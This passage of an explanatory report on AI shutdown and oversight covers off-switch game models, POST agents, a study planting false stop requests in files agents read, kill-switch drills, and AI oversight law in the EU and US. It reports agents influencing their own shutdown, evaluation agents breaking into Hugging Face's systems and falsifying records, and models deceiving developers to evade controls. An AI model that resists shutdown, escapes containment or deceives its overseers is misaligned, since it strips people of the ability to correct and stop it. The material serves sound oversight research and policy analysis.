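This is still better than switching off unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time.

If the agent is more confident, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e. Deferring is then better only if e is below about 0.095.

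| Clerk's error rate | Value of deferring, agent 60% sure | Value of deferring, agent 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 8.98 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 8.45 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| *Best alternative* | *0 (switch off)* | *8.5 (act)* |

An agent that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Sometimes that is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. (Their own model of human error is kinder than a fixed rate, because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake.)

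An overconfident agent can bypass the clerk when it needs her check. Suppose the clerk is wrong 10% of the time, and the agent is 95% sure when it should be only 60% sure. It acts because it expects a result of 8.5 from acting and 8.45 from deferring. The company's true expected result is −2 from acting and 4.6 from deferring. Making the agent unsure about everything would not solve the problem, because such an agent would be of little use.

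Later work has weakened the reassuring part of the result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that an agent has less reason to defer when it is too certain and knows that the human is irrational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person sees everything relevant, and finds that this gives the agent new incentives to disable the switch. For example, the agent may have read a message explaining a supplier's new account, while the clerk sees only that the account has changed. She sensibly blocks the payment, but the agent expects her decision to be wrong. Showing her the message would help, although the paper warns that simple attempts to encourage deference can backfire.

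### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how interruptions affect what an agent learns. Suppose the payment agent learns by trial and error and gets 10 points for each foreign invoice it clears. If the clerk interrupts it on half of them, and it gets nothing for those, the agent may learn that foreign invoices are worth only 5 points each on average and start to neglect them. It may also learn that it scores better when the clerk is away.

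An agent is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't distort what it learns in this way. Some learning methods have this property or nearly do. An *off-policy* method updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, even if someone has just forced it to do something else. The estimate for a foreign invoice therefore stays at 10. Orseau and Armstrong showed that such methods can still learn the best policy as if nobody had interfered, provided the interruptions leave enough opportunity to explore.

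The result covers only what an agent learns from past interruptions, not whether an agent that already understands the off switch will tamper with it. It also means the agent learns nothing from the clerk's judgement. If she keeps interrupting because the foreign invoices are fraudulent, a safely interruptible agent still values them at 10 points. In the off-switch game, by contrast, her decision is the most useful evidence the agent has.

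### Agents that don't mind when they stop

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocent will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so. An earlier abstract of the paper adds that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

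A small change in what an agent can achieve can end its indifference to when it is halted. Suppose an agent is exactly indifferent between clearing 300 invoices before a halt at noon and 600 before a halt in the evening. If it could clear 601 before the evening halt, it would prefer that one.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents not to make such comparisons. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent. A POST agent would rather clear 300 invoices by noon than 280 by noon, but it has no preference between a result at noon and a result in the evening, however good either is. Thornley compares this to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chocolate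 chips over plain mint.

Such an agent would behave differently from one that maximizes its expected score if a halt could come at noon or in the evening and the agent could make the noon halt less likely by diverting some effort from its work.

| | Chance of a halt at noon | Invoices if halted at noon | Invoices if halted in the evening | Expected invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the halt alone | 50% | 300 | 600 | 450 |
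| Influence the halt | 10% | 280 | 580 | 550 |

The maximizer interferes, because 550 is more than 450. The POST agent compares noon outcomes only with each other, and does the same for evening outcomes. Interfering means 20 fewer invoices in either case, so the agent doesn't interfere with the halt, given some further conditions that Thornley sets out.

In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models this way, giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of run. On multiple-choice questions much like the table, the average probability of influencing the shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. The training had a real effect on unfamiliar questions, but the probabilities remained well above zero, and answering questions about points is much simpler than working as an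 agent.

The first of Thorstad's two objections to this line of work is that Thornley's theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to drop it once asked. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to POST, which Thornley offers as a third line of defence in case developers fail to produce agents that care about such requests.

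Thorstad's second objection is that a longer run is often better, but a POST agent won't reliably choose it, however much extra good it could do. This would matter little for the payment agent, because Ruth Hallam decides when its authorisation expires, so the agent doesn't need to. It could be a much bigger problem for an agent whose job includes keeping a service running.

POST by itself also gives no guarantee about sub-agents that an agent creates, as a reply to a reader concedes in a discussion of the experiments. Exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, but other sub-agents might not.

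*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the uncertainty of the off-switch game with the kind of incomplete preferences that Thornley uses.

### Rules inside the model and switches outside it

AI companies have mostly taken the more direct approach of telling the model to accept being stopped. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, tells the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight, including people's ability to shut it down. It allows Claude to disagree openly but not to resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Microsoft AI's draft code for its models also tells them to accept shutdown.

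Such a rule applies wherever the model runs, even where nobody has installed a switch. A cooperative agent can also stop more cleanly, for example by reporting which payments it has already sent.

The model has to decide whether a request to stop is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) planted unauthorised stop requests in files that agents read during their work. When the agents could not check who had sent the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 false requests, while Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. The models that were best at obeying genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with false ones. A company should therefore give its agent a way to verify a digital signature on a stop request. Otherwise, anyone who can send the agent a file, such as an invoice, may be able to stop it.

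The more fundamental weakness of relying on the model to stop itself is common-mode failure. The same training produces the model's ordinary behaviour and its willingness to stop, so if that training has gone wrong, both may be faulty. A block on the agent's bank access would fail for different reasons, such as a bug or an expired password. Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, therefore recommends keeping the controls outside the agent's reasoning.

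Such controls already exist as products. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

A *keep-alive signal* is a message that a system must keep receiving in order to run. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests this for data-centre chips, with the system operating only if a message arrives from the authorities every minute. The payment agent's access to the bank could likewise expire every minute unless Farouk's software renewed it. The agent would then stop if the signal were lost, whereas it would keep running if an ordinary stop command were lost. The drawback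 is that a brief network fault would also stop it.

*The shutdown problem*, an online essay about incomplete preferences, argues that removing an agent's means of resisting is difficult and makes the agent less useful, because the tools that make it useful also give it influence. It therefore recommends working on the agent's motives. This is persuasive for a general-purpose agent with a web browser and broad access, but much less so for the payment agent, which needs only a few systems that the company or its bank can block. For such an agent, the company should rely on the outside switch and treat the model's cooperation as helpful but not necessary.

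### Practising a stop

A company tests its switch by using it in a drill. Farouk halts the agent without warning on an ordinary afternoon while a colleague times each step. The colleague then attempts a small test payment with the agent's old credentials, looks for helpers that are still running, and compares the company's records with the bank's. Farouk's deputy runs the same drill while Farouk is on holiday. The agent makes 1.25 payments a minute, so a fifteen-minute drill delays about 19 invoices.

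Even if twelve monthly drills all succeed, the switch's true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. After a year of weekly drills without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 6%. Both figures assume that the drills resemble a real emergency, so some should take place at month-end, when the agent is busiest.

Replaying old work allows far more tests of the model's own response. Biyani and colleagues cut off a recording of an agent at work, insert a request to stop and see what the model does next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. In the benchmark tests, the system didn't carry out any of the models' commands. AI judges were worse at recognising the tests as tests when the recordings came from real developers' conversations. The company could run the same kind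 of test with last month's invoices, but this wouldn't test whether the bank block works.

The company should also rehearse a halt that somebody else orders. In June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were released, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, as Abdulla (2026) recounts in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A company whose payment agent ran on one of those models would have lost the agent without doing anything wrong. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for this kind of disruption. For Hallam, that means keeping a list of invoices by due date and enough people who still know how to pay them.

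### What a kill switch can't do

Critics of kill switches point out that a switch can't undo harm or reach copies of an agent running elsewhere. OpenAI stopped its evaluation runs only after the agents had compromised Hugging Face's systems. A halt can't make stolen information secret again or retrieve a settled payment.

Copies of an AI system are hard to stop because each switch covers only the equipment its operator controls. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but he thinks doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible. Defenders also have to know where a system is running before they can isolate it.

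*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that switches can exist at many levels, from chips and data centres to networks and software. The person who controls a switch may not work for the company that built or owns the AI. Broad switches also do more collateral damage. Cutting power to a data centre, for example, stops every other customer's work there. Whoever orders a stop therefore has to find out where the trouble originates, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who controls that switch, and how to confirm that it worked.

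Farouk can answer most of these questions in advance. She needs out-of-hours telephone numbers for the bank, the model's vendor and the cloud provider, and an agreement with each about what it will do when she rings. If a copy of the agent ended up on a stranger's computer, she couldn't switch it off or erase the suppliers' details it had already read, but she could make sure the bank refused its payments.

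These limits are a reason to restrict what an agent can do in the first place, but the switch is still useful. Stopping a faulty agent after five minutes instead of fifteen prevents ten minutes of bad payments, even if the earlier ones can't be reversed. Vermeer worries more that companies won't use a switch, even where it is easy to build, because shutting down a system disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

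## What laws and official guidance require

A law that applies to every company reduces the competitive pressure to keep an agent running, and it can make a company answer to someone other than its own managers. Such laws can be compared by whether they require a named person to be responsible for the system, an independent check on it, a way to stop it, and tests of that stopping method.

No AI law in force in December 2026 requires all three safeguards: accountable owners, independent checks and stop conditions. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but the EU has postponed them. California, New York and Illinois regulate only the developers of the most powerful models. Other public bodies have published voluntary guidance.

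| Instrument | Legal force in December 2026 | Named person? | Independent check? | A stop that exists and works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but the duties begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Users must assign people to oversee the system | Rarely, since most providers assess themselves | A stop must exist and the provider must test the system, but users needn't rehearse a stop |
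| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No, though a voluntary code asks for clear responsibilities | The code gives outside evaluators a role, and the Commission can evaluate models | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Only contacts for regulators | No | No |
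| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Contacts, and auditors examine the powers of senior staff | Yes, once a year | No |
| Federal proposals | None | None reported | Outside evaluators | Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model in narrow cases |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Recommends clear responsibilities | Recommends testing | Recommends a way to take agents offline |
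| Financial Stability Board's draft | Voluntary | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| NIST's risk framework | Voluntary | Recommends that executives take responsibility | Recommends assessors who didn't build the system | Recommends a way to deactivate it |

None of the binding oversight rules in this table cover Ruth Hallam's payment agent. Paying suppliers is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and her company doesn't develop frontier models. Ordinary law on contracts, negligence and data protection still applies to the company, but no AI law requires it to name her as the accountable owner, hire an independent auditor or build in a way to stop the agent.

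### What Article 14 asks of designers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires *providers*, the companies that develop a high-risk system or sell it under their own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and serving as a safety component in certain regulated products.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood after amendments in July 2026, lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

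- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The second item requires less than it seems to, because a person can be aware of automation bias and still be affected by it, as the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment probably were. A provider could probably satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning, which would do little for the patients.

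The stop requirement is stronger. The system has to halt in a *safe state*, so a button that only ends the program may not be enough. If the payment agent were a high-risk system, its vendor would have to consider payments the agent had sent to the bank but not yet recorded. Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems against the Act's requirements, including this one. But a stop often fails for local reasons that the vendor can't discover before the sale, such as an expired password or a deputy who doesn't know the procedure.

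Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, so the exception covers many of the cases where a false match could do the most harm.

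Two people who look at the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score may well make the same mistake, so their checks aren't necessarily independent. The Act requires them to verify the match separately, but it doesn't require either of them to use evidence that the system didn't supply.

### What Article 26 asks of users

Article 26 applies to *deployers*, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign its oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The authority requirement is the most useful of these because it seems to rule out a clerk who has to call the finance director before stopping the system.

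This role still falls short of an owner's. The overseer doesn't have to approve the system's purpose or permissions, and no rule prevents the overseer from earning a bonus that depends on keeping the system running. A company could make a junior employee the overseer and then blame that person after an accident. The requirement that the overseer have authority makes this harder, but a company can grant authority on paper and discourage the overseer from using it.

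Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. This duty is a kind of stop condition, although it sets no numerical threshold or deadline.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a large gap between the two articles. Providers must build oversight measures or specify them for deployers, but in their reading deployers don't have to implement the specified measures. They note that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms.

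The gap may be narrower than they suggest. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. If the instructions tell the deployer to have someone review every rejected job application, a company that doesn't do so seems to be in breach. How much this narrows the gap depends heavily on how specific the instructions are, and a provider that wants to sell its system has little reason to make them demanding.

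### A delay of sixteen months or more

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). ComplexDiscovery reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

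A main reason was that the technical standards were late. These are supposed to define for providers what a duty such as "effective" oversight means in practice, and Gardhouse and colleagues expected them in the last quarter of 2026. A company that uses an agent to screen job applicants in December 2026 therefore has no duty under Article 14 or 26, though it may well have duties under data protection and employment law.

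### Why the high-risk rules suit agents poorly

The high-risk rules apply according to a system's *intended purpose*, but an agent's risk depends at least as much on its tools and permissions. If Hallam's company let the payment agent edit suppliers' bank details, the agent would become far more dangerous without any change in its purpose. The delay gives lawmakers time to address this deeper problem.

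General-purpose agents are especially hard to classify because the same product can book flights and rank job applicants. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the other materials suggest that such uses are feasible. This is a sensible way to prevent evasion. Narrower systems can also be difficult to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

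They also doubt that Article 14's controls will work on agents. People can't follow an agent's behaviour in real time if it acts at superhuman speed. A switch that trips after certain events works only if someone has anticipated them, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do something nobody anticipated. Rolling the system back requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

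The objection about speed is persuasive, but the one about anticipation is weaker. A limit of two payments a minute and a rule to halt if the bank's list stops arriving both apply whatever has gone wrong. Designers have to anticipate which effects would be unacceptable, which is much easier than anticipating every cause. Irreversible actions are a real problem, and the best response is to restrict them beforehand, which Article 14 doesn't clearly require.

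Providers that build an agent on somebody else's model have to explain the agent's limitations, but they may also lack the information to do so. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't make model developers disclose enough detail.

### The Commission and the largest models

A separate part of the AI Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can perform many tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks that could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. The Omnibus did not delay these rules, and the Commission's AI Office took on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

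The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for enforcement when the same company makes both an agent and the general-purpose model behind it. If Hallam's vendor had built a high-risk agent on another company's model, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model.

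A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. When Gardhouse and colleagues were writing, 24 developers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, and they must not deploy a model if they find its risk unacceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific guidance in the code on oversight protocols or emergency stops while an agent runs.

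The AI Office may also struggle to use its powers. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff across six units, while METR, which focuses on a much narrower set of risks, had 30. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary equivalent to $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical staff at METR. The Act doesn't specify where the AI Office will get the computing power for its evaluations.

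### Does the AI Act cover internal tests?

The Commission's powers may not cover the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the exemption covers such testing.

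Both sides can find support in the text. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The companies had meant to keep their agents inside such an environment, so an accidental escape doesn't fit the definition well.

The rules on systemic risk give the Commission a better argument. Developers must assess and reduce the systemic risks that stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. They must also notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk. These duties would make little sense if the law applied only after release. A case may soon settle the question. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the Commission plans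 to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws regulate the developer, which avoids the difficulty of classifying uses. Their main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This is simpler than the EU's approach, but it leaves out smaller developers and companies that only use agents.

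California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. According to a summary by Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release reports on their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also confidentially disclose summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and imposes financial penalties.

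New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. They cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

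They also removed the requirement that came closest to naming an owner. The original version required each developer to designate senior compliance personnel, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. Under the final text, a large developer gives the state three contacts, one of whom receives official inquiries. That person needn't have any power over the model. Another clause preserves the developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, which makes the problem of many hands more likely.

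New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger, a shorter deadline than California's. But it defines incidents narrowly. In the State Senate's text, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the July break-in at Hugging Face, but an event like it might still qualify under a separate heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified records during an evaluation of something else, so a regulator could argue that the break-in qualifies, and a company could dispute that.

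None of the three laws requires a stop, but they make a company's own promises enforceable. In New York and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If the framework commits the company to pause at a certain threshold, ignoring that commitment is illegal. The company can still rewrite the commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws therefore do more to discourage secret violations than to prevent a company from openly weakening its rules.

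### Who counts as an independent auditor in Illinois

Illinois went further than the other two. Under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the auditor's independence mainly in financial terms. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but whether and how much it pays may not depend on the result. The auditor must also be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

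The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises or restricting note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on it and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

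The definition doesn't fully cover the three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012. It addresses financial independence but lets the developer choose the auditor and switch to another the next year. The auditor therefore has a reason to keep the developer happy, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron. Illinois doesn't require the random assignment or the central fund used in the Gujarat experiment. It is also somewhat unclear whether a large consulting contract counts as a "financial interest" under the Act. The definition doesn't prevent an auditor from using the developer's own AI to search the developer's records, which would weaken technical independence.

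Under the statute, the auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with its legal obligations and assesses the developer's internal controls. This is narrower than the examination of model risks and mitigations described in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore receive a clean report.

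The auditor must assess in the report how the developer designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance. This requirement is unusually valuable because it gives an outsider a reason to check whether those staff have real authority. An auditor who took this seriously could ask whether they have ever delayed a release and who could overrule them. Unlike Britain's regime for senior bankers, however, the law doesn't make them answer personally to a regulator.

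### Two proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In June 2026 they published an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main elements as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the verification requirement as a dramatic expansion of Illinois's audits.

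In October, Politico published a competing draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to report them within 72 hours of finishing their assessment (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

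The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

This would be the only American instrument discussed here that lets the government order a stop, but the word "imminent" makes the condition very hard to meet. In the July incident, OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its own agents were doing. An outside official would have to establish the danger before it materialised. The official would also have to persuade a court of it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The evaluators would not need a licence.

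Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, because courts could read its short list of grounds for blocking a model as exhaustive. Anthropic defended the bill as sensible policy that it had advocated openly since June, and has promised to revise the wording that would override some state laws.

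The draft Great American AI Act had a similar problem, because for three years it would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it harmful overall. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028. If Congress overrode them in 2027 and its own verification scheme started late, developers could go for years without any compulsory audit. Illinois combines state and federal rules better, by letting a developer comply with an equivalent federal rule instead, provided that rule also requires independent audits.

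Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been preparing a separate bill. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Advice that companies may ignore

Some official guidance suits agents better than the law does. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls throughout the agent's life and help users act responsibly.

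Under this framework, the company restricts the agent's tools and data and decides in advance which actions, especially irreversible ones, need human approval. It also arranges a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Hallam's authorisation record would fit easily within the framework. Apart from its lack of legal force, the framework's main weakness is that it recommends testing and monitoring but does not require anyone independent to do them.

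The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies. It cannot bind banks, but its members often adopt its recommendations, so its June 2026 consultation could be influential. One example in the draft is human intervention after a low confidence score, the arrangement that Shankar Siva criticised. If national regulators copied that example into their rules, a bank could comply without any trigger independent of the AI.

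The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023, before agents were common, but it covers all three tests. Under the framework, executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. The organisation should have a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and the people responsible for doing this should understand their role.

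NIST turned to agents more directly in 2026. In January it asked the public for information on securing them, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and authorise what they do. This work is less ambitious than an oversight law but possibly more useful to Hallam, because a company can't reliably revoke an agent's access without knowing which agent is using it.

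### How to test whether oversight complies

A regulator still has to decide whether a company's oversight is adequate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to check whether the company has told the overseer about automation bias, provided training and included a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly.

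Checklists are quick and easy to use, but a company can pass one without effective oversight. Experiments provide much better evidence, but they require time and expertise, and their results may not apply in other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear answer.

It may be better to divide the work by the kind of requirement. A document can show whether Hallam has authority to suspend the agent or whether anyone has assigned a deputy, but not whether the clerk notices forged invoices. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) makes a related distinction, listing separate methods for checking that an organisation has documented its oversight and for checking that operators can actually supervise the system and intervene.

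Planted faults can turn the second kind of requirement into a number. Suppose a regulator requires an overseer to catch at least a share p of bad outputs and wants 95% confidence in the result. If she catches every planted fault, the number of faults n must be large enough that

pⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Required catch rate | Planted faults, all caught | Working days at two a day |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 7 |
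| 90% | 29 | 15 |
| 95% | 59 | 30 |
| 99% | 299 | 150 |

If the vendor releases a new model every eight weeks, the company has 40 working days to test the clerk on each version. That is enough time to demonstrate a catch rate of 95%, but not 99%. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often companies should repeat such tests, or whether a change of staff should require a new test.

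Choosing the pass mark is harder than doing the arithmetic, because people disagree about what a correct output would be for some duties, such as avoiding unfair decisions. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement can count as compliant, and a company can argue after an accident that its design was the best available. Langer and colleagues worry that the uncertainty will burden small businesses most, because they can't afford a compliance department. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing pass marks for a few common uses and requiring companies to write down their own in advance where no official one exists.

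The stop is easier to test than the overseer. An inspector could simply ask for an unannounced drill like Dina Farouk's and time it.
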